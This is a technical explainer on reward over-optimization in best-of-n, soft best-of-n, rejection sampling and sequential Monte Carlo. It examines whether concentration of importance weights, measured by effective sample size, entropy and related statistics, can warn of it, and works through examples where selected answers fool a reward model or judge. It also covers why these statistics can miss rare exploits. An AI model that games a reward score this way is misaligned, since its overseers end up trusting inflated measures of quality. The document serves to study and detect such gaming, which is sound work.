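# Importance weight concentration as an early warning of reward over-optimization

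## Selecting outputs by a reward score, and why the weights might give a warning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and each run draws one answer at random from that distribution. The unmodified model is called the *reference policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are texts. One way to get better answers without retraining is to draw several, score each with a computer program, and favor those with high scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that developers also use such methods throughout the later training of leading models.

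The reward score is a stand-in for quality, and the harder one selects on it, the more its errors matter. Checking real quality usually takes people and money, but selection provides a weight for each output with little extra work. The weight is the factor by which selection multiplies that output's probability. The weights can be spread evenly or concentrated on a few outputs. The standard measures of concentration are chiefly the effective sample size (roughly, how many equally weighted samples the weighted ones are worth) and the entropy of the weights. One proposal is to monitor these measures and treat growing concentration as an early sign that selection is exploiting errors in the score.

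### Proxy reward and true reward

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems that later work on selection has used heavily. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. A small language model that attempts this problem a hundred times will often answer 6, but it will sometimes make a mistake, such as reading "two dozen" as 12 and answering 3.

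Anyone with the answer key can mark these attempts, but a reward model has to score them from the text alone. It is usually a language model altered to output one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training method, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and training adjusts the scores until the preferred answer tends to score higher. Cobbe and colleagues instead trained their model, which they call a verifier, to predict whether a solution reaches the right final answer.

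The number that comes out is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality actually wanted, which for Beth's cookies is 1 for an answer of 6 and 0 for anything else. Elsewhere it may be human judgment or some trusted substitute. Even in arithmetic the measured version has flaws. Another problem that Cobbe and colleagues print asks how many sodas remain after a party; the recorded solution adds a stray 3 and gets 11, while the figures in the question give 14. A checker that compares answers with the key would mark the correct solution wrong. (Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors that break them.)

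### Over-optimization, proxy error and noise

*Reward over-optimization* occurs when stronger selection raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this on GSM8K in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. With a weak reward model, the score of the selected answer kept rising with the number of candidates, while accuracy peaked and then dropped. With a better reward model, choosing among 256 candidates improved accuracy for all three language models they tried. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy decline beyond 400 candidates, and suspected that some solutions were fooling the verifier. Careful measurement came later because human preference data are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a fixed "gold-standard"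 reward model in place of human judgments.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the top-scoring answer out of many tends to be one that the reward model overrates, and more candidates mean more chances of a large overestimate.

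Many proxy errors do not cause over-optimization. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so selection picks the right answers. A reward model can also misrank many pairs of answers and remain useful. Over-optimization requires average quality to fall somewhere as the score rises. Otherwise, drawing more candidates and keeping the one with the highest score cannot lower the expected true reward. Khalaf and colleagues accordingly allow for four curves under increasing selection: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to work out when accuracy keeps improving and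 when it starts to fall.

*Proxy exploitation* is a related but broader notion. It means selecting outputs because the proxy overstates their true reward, and it can happen without any fall in quality. Wahi reports that a prompt change that adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Much of the literature calls both notions "reward hacking", which hides the difference.

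Measurement noise is also a problem. If a tester takes one answer to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and finds an accuracy near 90 percent, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so a one-point dip between two settings may be chance. Schweisthal and colleagues note that estimates from logged answers get noisier as selection gets stronger, because the answers that strong selection favors rarely appear in the log. The true reward is therefore hardest to estimate from logs when selection is strong, which is also when one most wants to know it.

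### Four ways to select, and their weights

*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The only control is n.

*Soft best-of-n* also draws n outputs but then picks one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward times a strength setting. At strength zero every candidate has an equal chance; at very high strength the method turns into best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced it. (Anyone comparing formulas should know that λ stands for a temperature in that paper, so that small values select harder, and for an inverse temperature in Khalaf and colleagues, where large values do.)

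In *rejection sampling*, the designer first chooses a weight function w, which sets how much more likely each output should become based on its proxy reward, and a cap M at least as large as the largest weight. The sampler draws an output and accepts it with probability w/M, or else discards it and tries again. On average it accepts one draw in M. Huang and colleagues use a version with a fixed number of draws, which returns one further draw if it accepts none of them.

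*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC), also known as particle filtering, works on unfinished outputs. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the cycle in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. The language model extends each partial solution, or particle, by one step. A process reward model, which rates partial work, then gives each particle a weight, and the sampler redraws the whole set in proportion to the weights, so strong particles tend to be copied and weak ones dropped. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), the weight is the particle's new score divided by its previous one. Redrawing moves computation toward promising partial texts before they are complete (*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2025). But if the reward model is wrong early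 on, redrawing can permanently remove useful partial solutions, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026).

All four methods take the reference distribution and turn it into another one. The *importance weight* of an output y compares the two:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{selected}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

An output with a weight of 1 is as likely after selection as before, and one with a weight of 50 is fifty times as likely. For soft best-of-n with many candidates, the weight is proportional to the exponential factor in the method's definition. For best-of-n, if no scores are tied and no single output has appreciable probability, the weight is n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of reference outputs that score lower. With 16 candidates, the best output has a weight of 16 and a middling one has a weight of about 0.0005. Schweisthal and colleagues derive a more general formula that still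 requires only an output's rank among other draws, which is useful because many commercial models return text without its probabilities.

An invented case shows how weights and over-optimization can go together. Suppose that for some problem 70 percent of the reference policy's answers are correct, 29 percent are wrong in ordinary ways and score low, and 1 percent are wrong but phrased so that they get the top score. Best-of-n then behaves like this:

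| Candidates (n) | Chance of returning a trick answer | Weight of the trick answers | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 95% |
| 16 | 15% | 15 | 85% |
| 64 | 47% | 47 | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 92 | 8% |

The expected proxy reward rises on every line. Accuracy is highest at four candidates, where selection has removed nearly all the ordinary mistakes and the trick answers are still rare.

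The usual measure of how far selection has moved from the reference policy is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the importance weight over selected outputs. It is zero when selection changes nothing. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n−1)/n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* recounts that earlier work treated this as the exact value until later proofs showed it was an upper bound. At 256 candidates the bound is 4.5, and the actual figure in the invented case is 4.0. Training methods often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep a model near its starting point. The ideal solution to that trade-off is the same exponential reweighting that soft best-of-n approximates.

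*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions, estimating averages under a new distribution from draws of the old one takes roughly e^KL draws, where KL is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. For a divergence of 4.0, that is about 55 draws.

### The argument for a warning

The argument for watching the weights is that answers a reward model scores too highly are rare under the reference policy, so they can dominate the output only if selection gives them large weights. Computing the weights takes very little work, while labels of true reward are expensive. Concentration in the weights should therefore show up before anyone can see the true reward fall.

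If answers with a combined reference probability p make up a share q of what selection returns, their average weight is q/p, whatever the selection method. Tracking the weights probably adds little computation, because SMC implementations already compute the effective sample size as they run. Some, such as the one in *Sampling for Quality* (2026), redraw their particles only when it drops below a threshold. Labels are easy to get on a benchmark with an answer key, but there is no answer key for a problem that a user has just typed in.

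The assumption that exploits are rare is more doubtful. They might be rare because developers can fit reward models to the kind of answers the reference policy gives, so the average error on such answers tends to be small. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error is 0.01, then at most 4 percent of reference answers can be misjudged by half a point or more. The research group EleutherAI starts from a similar premise in reinforcement learning, where it uses importance sampling to look for exploits while their probability is still low. But the 4 percent limit applies only to large errors, and small enough errors could affect every answer. Wahi argues that an exploit may already be close to the model's ordinary behavior, so that a slight shift is enough to favor it. If three in ten reference answers contain the exploit, their average weight cannot exceed about 3.3, even if selection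 returns only answers that contain it.

It is also unclear whether anyone would see a large weight in time, because the weights cover only the candidates that were drawn. If each candidate has a 1 percent chance of being a trick answer, a batch of 100 contains no trick answers 37 percent of the time, and its weights then give no warning.

A large weight can also mark a good answer, because good answers can be rare too. A weak model may solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, and a reward model that correctly picks out that attempt will give it a large weight. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post about policies that play Wordle, reports an effective sample size of 0.00 for every confirmed exploiting policy evaluated, but the best honestly improved policy reached only 0.03, which is also below the author's threshold for a reliable reading.

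Weight concentration is easy to compute at every setting, while labels arrive in occasional batches, but this does not make it change sooner. A useful alarm needs *lead time*, which is some further increase in selection between the warning and the point where the true reward begins to fall. Much of the interest in the idea comes from SMC, where Giannone and colleagues tracked both effective sample size and weight entropy and found that higher effective sample size went with more solved problems. Their term "premature exploitation" means committing too soon to a few partial solutions, which an overconfident reward model can cause even when no answer was built to fool it. A correlation with final success does not show whether the weights concentrated before quality fell or at the same time.

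## Computing the concentration statistics

All the usual measures of concentration use normalized weights. For N outputs with weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, dividing each weight by the total gives normalized weights $\bar w_1, \dots, \bar w_N$ that add up to 1. The division cancels any constant factor, which is convenient because a reward score often fixes the weights only up to such a factor. The running example has eight outputs with normalized weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and five of 0.04.

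### Three counts and their order

The *effective sample size* (ESS) is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar w_i^2}$$

In the example, the squared normalized weights add up to 0.308, so the ESS is about 3.25. Dividing by N gives the *ESS fraction*, here 0.41. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) interprets the ESS as the average number of pairs we would have to draw to get two matching outputs, if we draw with replacement and in proportion to the weights. Here a pair matches with probability 0.308, so the first match takes 3.25 pairs on average.

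The *weight entropy* is $H = -\sum_i \bar w_i \log \bar w_i$, which is 1.54 in the example with natural logarithms. Its maximum is $\log N$, so raw entropies from batches of different sizes are hard to compare. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it is another effective sample count, about 4.7 out of 8 in the example.

The third count is the inverse of the largest normalized weight. Here that weight is 0.5, so the count is 2. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016) proposed this count as an alternative to ESS in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*. All three counts equal N when the weights are equal and 1 when a single output has all the weight. Ecologists use the same formulas to count species, with each species' share of the population in place of the weights.

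The inverse largest weight never exceeds the ESS, and the ESS never exceeds the exponential entropy. Each count is 1 divided by a summary of the normalized weights. The ESS uses their arithmetic mean, with each weight counted in proportion to itself (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 and so on), which gives 0.308. The exponential entropy uses the geometric mean with the same weighting, 0.214, and the inverse largest weight uses the maximum, 0.5. A geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean, which is never above the maximum, and taking inverses reverses the order.

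ESS is also at most the square of the inverse largest weight, since the sum of squares includes the square of the largest weight. (Martino and Elvira print this limit as twice the inverse largest weight, which is a slip. One weight of 0.1 and ninety of 0.01 give an ESS of about 53, while twice the inverse largest weight is only 20.)

The three counts differ in how much they depend on the small weights. Replacing the five weights of 0.04 with twenty of 0.01 raises the exponential entropy from 4.7 to 6.2, but raises ESS only from 3.25 to 3.31 and leaves the inverse largest weight at 2. Entropy is therefore better for tracking the many low-weight outputs, and the other two are better for detecting when a few outputs dominate.

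### Acceptance rate, ESS fraction and KL divergence

Dividing the three counts by N gives estimates of quantities that describe the selection method itself. In the example, multiplying the normalized weights by 8 gives 4, 1.6, 0.8 and five weights of 0.32. These average 1, as importance weights relative to the reference policy should. A rejection sampler needs a cap of at least 4 for these weights, and with a cap of 4 it accepts one draw in four.

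| Count | Value for the eight weights | Divided by 8 | What the divided value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse largest weight | 2 | 0.25 | Acceptance rate with the tightest cap, 1/max w |
| ESS | 3.25 | 0.41 | 1/(mean of w² under the reference policy) |
| Exponential entropy | 4.7 | 0.58 | exp(−KL) |

The same argument about averages then gives

$$\text{acceptance rate} \;\le\; \text{ESS fraction} \;\le\; e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$$

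The mean of w² in the table is the *coverage coefficient*, about 2.5 here.

These quantities can differ greatly. Chatterjee and Diaconis use an example that amounts to counting heads in 100 tosses, where the reference coin is fair and the target coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 for exp(KL) and about 2.8 million for the coverage coefficient, and the largest weight is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Choosing the sample size from the coverage coefficient would therefore require roughly 750 times as many draws as choosing it from the KL divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis regard the larger figure as needlessly cautious.

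An acceptance rate also depends on the chosen cap. Raising the cap from 4 to 8 halves the rate to 0.125, even though the concentration of the weights doesn't change. When the cap is not tight, the mean weight divided by the largest weight is a safer measure than the share of accepted draws.

### Which weights to use in each method

The weights must be those of the candidates sampled from the reference policy, before selection. Hard best-of-n gives the winner weight 1 and the other candidates weight 0, so the ESS of these weights is 1 at every n, regardless of how good the reward model is. The informative weights are the rank-based ones relative to the reference policy.

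Schweisthal and colleagues estimate them from a pool of m draws, with m larger than n. Imagine picking n of the m draws at random and running best-of-n on that group. A draw with L lower-scoring draws beneath it, and no ties, wins in the following share of all possible groups:

$$\bar w = \binom{L}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{m}{n}$$

These shares add up to 1, so they can be used directly in the formulas for the three counts. For n = 4 and a pool of 8, they are 0.5, 0.286, 0.143, 0.057 and 0.014 for the top five draws and zero for the bottom three, which gives an ESS of 2.8. If all scores are distinct, the shares depend only on m and n, not on the scores or the prompt. When m equals n, the top draw has a share of 1 and the rest have zero. Small pools also give a lower ESS fraction. For n = 4, it is 0.35 with 8 draws and 0.40 with 16, compared with 0.44 in an unlimited pool.

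Language models sometimes give the same answer more than once, particularly when the answers are short. Let L be the number of draws that score below the repeated answer and E the number that score at or below it. The answer's total share is then

$$\left[\binom{E}{n} - \binom{L}{n}\right] \Big/ \binom{m}{n}$$

Suppose the top answer appears three times in the pool of eight. Its share at n = 4 is 0.93. The ESS is 1.2 if the three copies are merged into one output, and 3.4 if the share is split evenly among them. Keeping the copies separate matches the definition of the coverage coefficient, which averages over draws. Merging them is closer to what a reader would mean by variety. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, different answers that tie can also split their group's total share evenly.

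Soft best-of-n is simpler, at least at first sight. Its selection probabilities

$$\bar w_i = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

are already normalized weights, where $s_i$ is the proxy reward and β the selection strength. (In code, subtract the highest score from all the scores before exponentiating. This leaves the normalized weights unchanged and avoids overflow.) Unlike ranks, these weights respond to the gaps between scores, so one outlying score can take nearly all of the weight. Strictly, they hold only in the limit of many candidates. With n candidates, no output can become more than n times as likely as before. Its exact weight is n times its average chance of being picked when it competes with n−1 fresh draws, and a pool larger than n again allows an estimate.

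For rejection sampling, the concentration statistics should be computed from the weights of all proposals, including those the sampler discards. The accepted outputs all count equally, so an ESS computed from them alone is just the number accepted.

SMC has two sets of weights, incremental and accumulated. In the algorithm of *Sampling for Quality*, each extension of a particle yields an incremental weight, which multiplies the particle's accumulated weight. The resampling threshold applies to the ESS of the accumulated weights. Suppose one of four particles gets twice the incremental weight of the others three times in a row. The incremental weights have an ESS of 3.6 at each step, but the ESS of the accumulated weights falls from 3.6 to 2.6 and then to 1.8, because the favored particle is now eight times as heavy as each of the others. A sampler with a threshold of 2 would then resample,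 which would return the ESS to 4.

Logs should record the ESS immediately before each resampling and the time it took place. A sampler that resamples after every step carries no weights over from earlier steps, so its ESS measures only the concentration added by the latest step. To track concentration over a whole run, one can find the share of current particles descended from each initial particle and compute an ESS from those shares.

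In SMC, the incremental weight reduces to the reward factor if the sampler extends particles with the same next-token distribution that appears in its target. If the two distributions differ, for example because the sampler uses another temperature, the weight must also correct for the difference, so ESS can fall even when the reward is constant.

### One prompt or many

A test set gives one list of weights per prompt. One can compute an ESS fraction for each prompt and average them, or compute a single fraction from the pooled weights, and the results may differ a lot. For example, suppose two prompts have eight candidates each, with equal weights for the first prompt and all the weight on one candidate for the second. The ESS fractions are 1 and 0.125, which average 0.56. Pooling the normalized weights gives an ESS of 3.6 out of 16, a fraction of 0.22. When every prompt has the same number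 of candidates, the pooled fraction is the harmonic mean of the separate fractions, so the most concentrated prompts dominate it.

Pooling also requires normalizing the weights within each prompt first. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt doesn't necessarily score different prompts on the same scale. If all the answers to one prompt score five points higher than those to another, exponentiating at β = 1 makes their raw weights about 150 times as large, and a pooled ESS would mostly measure that gap.

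Pooling is normal when the goal is one average over a whole data set. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, pool over each training batch in reinforcement learning, with weights that compare the current model with the slightly older one that generated the texts. They found that the ESS fraction can be below 1 even when the two models should be identical, because the generation and training software differ slightly. To correct for this, they measure a baseline with no delay between the two models and divide later readings by it. For selection on single prompts, the median and the lowest tenth of the per-prompt fractions are more useful than any pooled number, since over-optimization on a few prompts may not show up in an average.

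### What ESS was designed to measure

ESS comes from the study of weighted averages. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, repeat a simple argument from a textbook by the statistician Art Owen. Take independent measurements that all have variance σ², and average them with fixed weights. The variance of the result is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \bar w_i^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\text{ESS}}$$

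The eight candidates in the running example are thus worth 3.25 equally weighted ones, in the sense that both averages are equally noisy.

Microsoft's developers used ESS for this purpose when they trained a customer-support bot on logs of an earlier version. In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) consider an example in which the earlier version picks one of 20 actions at random a tenth of the time, and the new policy agrees with it in half the cases and otherwise acts at random. They calculate that the log's ESS is only 1 percent of its nominal size. The developers took a low ESS to mean that they could not yet tell how good the new policy was, not that it was bad.

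Importance weights, however, are random, because they depend on the same sampled outputs that are being averaged. The formal definition of ESS is N times the variance of an ideal average, taken over draws from the selected distribution itself, divided by the variance of the weighted average. Elvira and colleagues trace how the usual formula follows from this definition. The derivation, which goes back to a 1992 technical report by Kong, ignores the bias of the weighted average and uses two Taylor approximations to reach N/(1 + Var w). Replacing the variance with its sample value then gives the usual formula. Elvira and colleagues found this last step written down only in a blog post by one of them.

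The ESS approximation leaves out the quantity being averaged. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note that it needs a weak correlation between the weights and that quantity. When the weights come from a proxy reward, they correlate with the true reward unless the proxy is uninformative about it, so ESS is only a rough guide to the precision of an estimated true reward.

The formula can overstate or understate the true ESS. Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a normal distribution from samples of another. When the two distributions had different centers, the formula overstated the true ESS, and more so as the centers moved apart. When the sampling distribution was somewhat too wide, the true ESS was above N, the formula's maximum. A low computed ESS therefore doesn't prove that an estimate is poor, and a high one can also mislead. For example, a hundred equally weighted answers have an ESS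 of 100, but if 1 percent of answers contain an exploit, the standard error of the estimated rate is about as large as the rate itself.

Owen's textbook also proposes a *reward-specific ESS*, which Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, write as

$$\text{ESS}_r = \frac{1}{\sum_i \tilde w_i^2}, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i\,|r_i|}{\sum_j w_j\,|r_j|}$$

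The reward r should be the one whose average we want to estimate, so computing the reward-specific ESS for true reward requires labels. Suppose that in the running example the right answers are those with weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.04, and the rest, including the heaviest, are wrong. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward-specific ESS is 2.7. The wrong answer with half of the weight adds nothing to this calculation because its reward is 0, so the reward-specific ESS is a poor warning sign by itself.

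Using a reward model's score in place of r creates another problem, because the zero point of such scores is often arbitrary and adding a constant to them changes the result. A large enough constant makes the result nearly equal to the ordinary ESS.

### Outputs missing from the sample

All of these counts are computed from the same samples they are used to check for adequacy, so they cannot reflect outputs that were never drawn. The ESS fraction also cannot fall below 1/N. In the coin example, its true value is about one in 2.8 million, but a sample of 1,000 can never give a value below one in 1,000.

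Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a related result about the usual estimate of the variance of an importance-sampling average. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have dropped below it, and that size is the same for every pair of distributions. Since some pairs need arbitrarily many samples for an accurate average, a small estimated variance is weak evidence that the sample is large enough. The sample size in the theorem is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, but the same problem appears at ordinary sizes in the coin example, where the estimated error stayed small while the actual error was large. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that self-normalized statistics, including ESS, may have this weakness too, but they have no proof.

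They suggest averaging the largest normalized weight over many repeated samples and accepting a sample size only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin example, this statistic did show that small samples were inadequate. The largest of N normalized weights is at least 1/N, so no batch of fewer than 100 candidates can pass at that threshold, and most uses of best-of-n on a single prompt have batches smaller than that.

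Another statistic, the *Pareto tail index*, uses the largest weights in the sample to extrapolate to larger ones. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the top N/5 or 3√N weights, whichever is fewer. Its shape parameter k describes how slowly large weights die out. For positive k, the chance of a weight above some large value w falls roughly as $w^{-1/k}$. The variance of the weights is finite if k is below 1/2. From 1/2 up to 1, the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, and from 1 onward neither is finite. In their simulations, estimates remained usable up to a k of about 0.7 after they replaced the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve, and they recommend a warning above 0.7. Vehtari's *Pareto-khat diagnostics* documents R functions for estimating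 k and for computing its threshold and the minimum sample size.

Small pools are a problem here too. To stabilize the fit, Vehtari and colleagues pull the estimate toward 0.5 as if they had ten extra observations at that value. With 64 candidates the fit uses only 12 weights, so 0.5 counts for 45 percent of the final estimate. Best-of-n weights also can never exceed n, so their variance is always finite, and a high estimate means that the pool is too small to show this limit.

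No statistic of the observed weights can rule out a high-weight output that the sample missed. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which their own test fails. Suppose there are a million equally likely outputs, and selection gives one of them slightly more than half of the total probability and divides the rest evenly among the others. A sample of 1,000 misses the favored output 99.9 percent of the time. All the observed weights are then equal and ESS is 1,000, the maximum for that sample, although the true ESS fraction is about four in a million.

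Checking the average weight would work in this case. Importance weights average 1 under the reference policy, but the observed ones average 0.5, so half of the selected probability is missing. But the check requires weights on an absolute scale. Exponentiated reward scores include an unknown constant that can normally be estimated only from the same sample, and the rank-based weights for best-of-n have the correct total by construction, even when probability is missing.

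## What concentration to expect from the sampler alone

Best-of-64 has an ESS fraction of about 0.03 under any reward model that never gives two outputs the same score, including a perfect one. All selection methods concentrate the weights to some extent, because they make some outputs more likely than others. How much depends largely on settings such as the number of candidates, the selection strength and the number of steps. A raw threshold on the ESS fraction therefore means little without knowing what value those settings would produce anyway.

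### Best-of-n

Without ties, the best-of-n weight $n u^{n-1}$ depends only on u, the share of reference outputs that score lower. If we draw an output from the reference policy, its u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however the scores themselves are distributed. The coverage coefficient is the average squared weight over that range:

$$\int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{ESS fraction} = \frac{2n-1}{n^2}$$

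The ESS fraction does not depend on the reward, so replacing the reward model with a random number generator would give the same value. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives an equivalent formula for the chi-squared divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient minus 1. In that paper, the formula is an upper bound that also holds when scores are tied.

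| n | ESS fraction | KL = log n − (n−1)/n | exp(−KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 3.17 | 0.042 |
| 256 | 0.0078 | 4.55 | 0.011 |

With about 16 or more candidates, the ESS fraction is close to 2/n, so doubling n halves it. An alarm set at 0.1 would go off at 20 candidates but not at 19 for every prompt and every reward model without ties, so it would only be a limit on n.

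Ties change this. Outputs with the same score all get the same weight, which is the average of $n u^{n-1}$ over the range of ranks that they occupy. Schweisthal and colleagues give the exact expression,

$$w = \frac{F^n - F_-^n}{F - F_-}$$

where $F$ is the share of reference outputs that score at or below the tied value and $F_-$ is the share that score strictly below it. Averaging removes the differences within the group, so ties raise the ESS fraction. A pass/fail checker is the extreme case. If half of the reference answers pass, best-of-16 gives each passing answer a weight of about 2 and each failing answer almost none. The ESS fraction is then 0.5, compared with 0.12 without ties, and more candidates hardly change it. In general, it levels off at the share of reference answers that have the top score. In the invented case where 1 percent of answers are trick answers with the top score,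 the ESS fraction at 256 candidates is 0.012. Those weights are *less* concentrated than the formula predicts, although 92 percent of the selected answers are trick answers.

A small set of possible answers has a similar effect. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the KL formula with exact values and finds it close when n is small relative to the number of possible answers. When n is much larger than that number, the true KL divergence levels off and the gap between it and the formula grows without limit. With ten equally likely answers, for example, the true value cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3, while the formula gives 4.55 at 256 candidates.

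The formula can be checked against data from Schweisthal and colleagues, who stored 512 responses to each of 3,973 GSM8K questions. They treated one response per question as the logged one, estimated its best-of-n weight from the other 511, and computed the ESS over all questions. At n = 256, the formula predicts an ESS of 3,973 × 0.0078, or about 31. But in a finite pool of 512, the top response gets an estimated weight of 256, the next about half of that, the next about a quarter, and so on. This raises the mean squared weight from 128 to about 171 and lowers the predicted ESS to 23. The reported ESS is about 25.

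At n = 512, the top response in each pool gets all the weight. Without ties, the ESS should be 7.8, and only 0.2 percent of questions should have a logged response with any weight. The reported values are about 10 and 0.5 percent. Repeated or tied top responses would raise both numbers. The approximate ESS figures cover both reward models in the experiment, although only the weaker one led to over-optimization.

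### Exponential weights and the scale of the reward

Exponential weights depend on the gaps between scores, so the units of the reward matter. Suppose that a prompt's scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of $e^{\beta r}$ is then $e^{\beta\mu + \beta^2\sigma^2/2}$, where β is the selection strength, or inverse temperature. Doubling β gives the average of the squared exponential, and dividing by the square of the first average gives the coverage coefficient:

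$$\frac{e^{2\beta\mu + 2\beta^2\sigma^2}}{\left(e^{\beta\mu + \beta^2\sigma^2/2}\right)^2} = e^{\beta^2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{ESS fraction} = e^{-\beta^2\sigma^2}$$

The KL divergence is β²σ²/2. The mean cancels, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the KL divergence or the ESS fraction, but multiplying the scores by a constant does. The ESS fraction is 0.78 when βσ is 0.5, 0.37 when it is 1, and 0.018 when it is 2. Doubling every score raises the ESS fraction to its fourth power, even though the ranking of the answers stays the same. Two reward models that rank the answers identically could therefore give ESS fractions of 0.37 and 0.018 at the same β.

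The scale can also change within a single run. *VGAS* (Kim, 2026) uses masked diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and fill in the tokens over many steps. The spread of the rewards varies several-fold across these steps, so a fixed temperature is too soft when the spread is small and too sharp when it is large. If the rewards are normally distributed and βσ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the ESS fraction falls from 0.78 to 0.11. Kim's sampler avoids this by standardizing the values at each step, which adjusts the temperature to their current spread.

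Another way to remove the scale is to replace each score by its rank. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, assume rewards calibrated so that, for each prompt, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The same calculation as before then gives an ESS fraction of

$$\frac{\tanh(\beta/2)}{\beta/2}$$

which is 0.76 at β = 2 and 0.20 at β = 10. As with best-of-n, the reading now depends only on the setting. Aminian and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n, but it is too loose to use as a baseline. With 16 candidates and β = 10 the bound is 2.77, while the actual value is at most 1.30.

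For soft best-of-n, the number of candidates also limits the concentration. No rule that returns one of n reference draws can have a lower ESS fraction than best-of-n without ties. A set of outputs can be returned only if at least one of them is among the n draws, and best-of-n already returns a top-scoring set every time this happens. With 16 candidates and βσ = 3, the normal formula gives 0.0001, but the ESS fraction of the exact weights can't be below 0.12. (The softmax weights of a single batch of 16 can go lower, to 1/16, because they leave out the competition with fresh draws.)

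### How SMC weights collapse with length

In SMC, weights can collapse even without a reward model. *Fight sample degeneracy and impoverishment in particle filters* (Li, Sun et al., 2013) reviews methods from fields such as target tracking and robotics, where the weights come from observations. After a few steps, most of the weight sits on a few particles. This also happens in language models. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi et al., 2026) uses SMC to favor texts to which the model itself assigns high probability. Some particles still accumulate most of the weight, and the sampler introduces this preference gradually during the first tokens to slow the accumulation.

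The cause is multiplication, which makes the logarithms of the incremental weights add up. If these log increments are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, their sum after k steps has variance kσ², and the ESS fraction without resampling is

$$e^{-k\sigma^2}$$

If each step adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ = 0.3 to the log weight, the effective sample size falls to about 0.41 of the number of samples after 10 steps and 0.011 after 50. This fraction will fall even if the reward model behaves identically at every step, so longer answers will look worse than shorter ones.

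*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of product, with the model's confidence in the tokens it has filled in as the incremental weight. Suppose one particle has a typical confidence of 0.95 per token and another 0.94. After 256 tokens, the first has 15 times the weight of the second.

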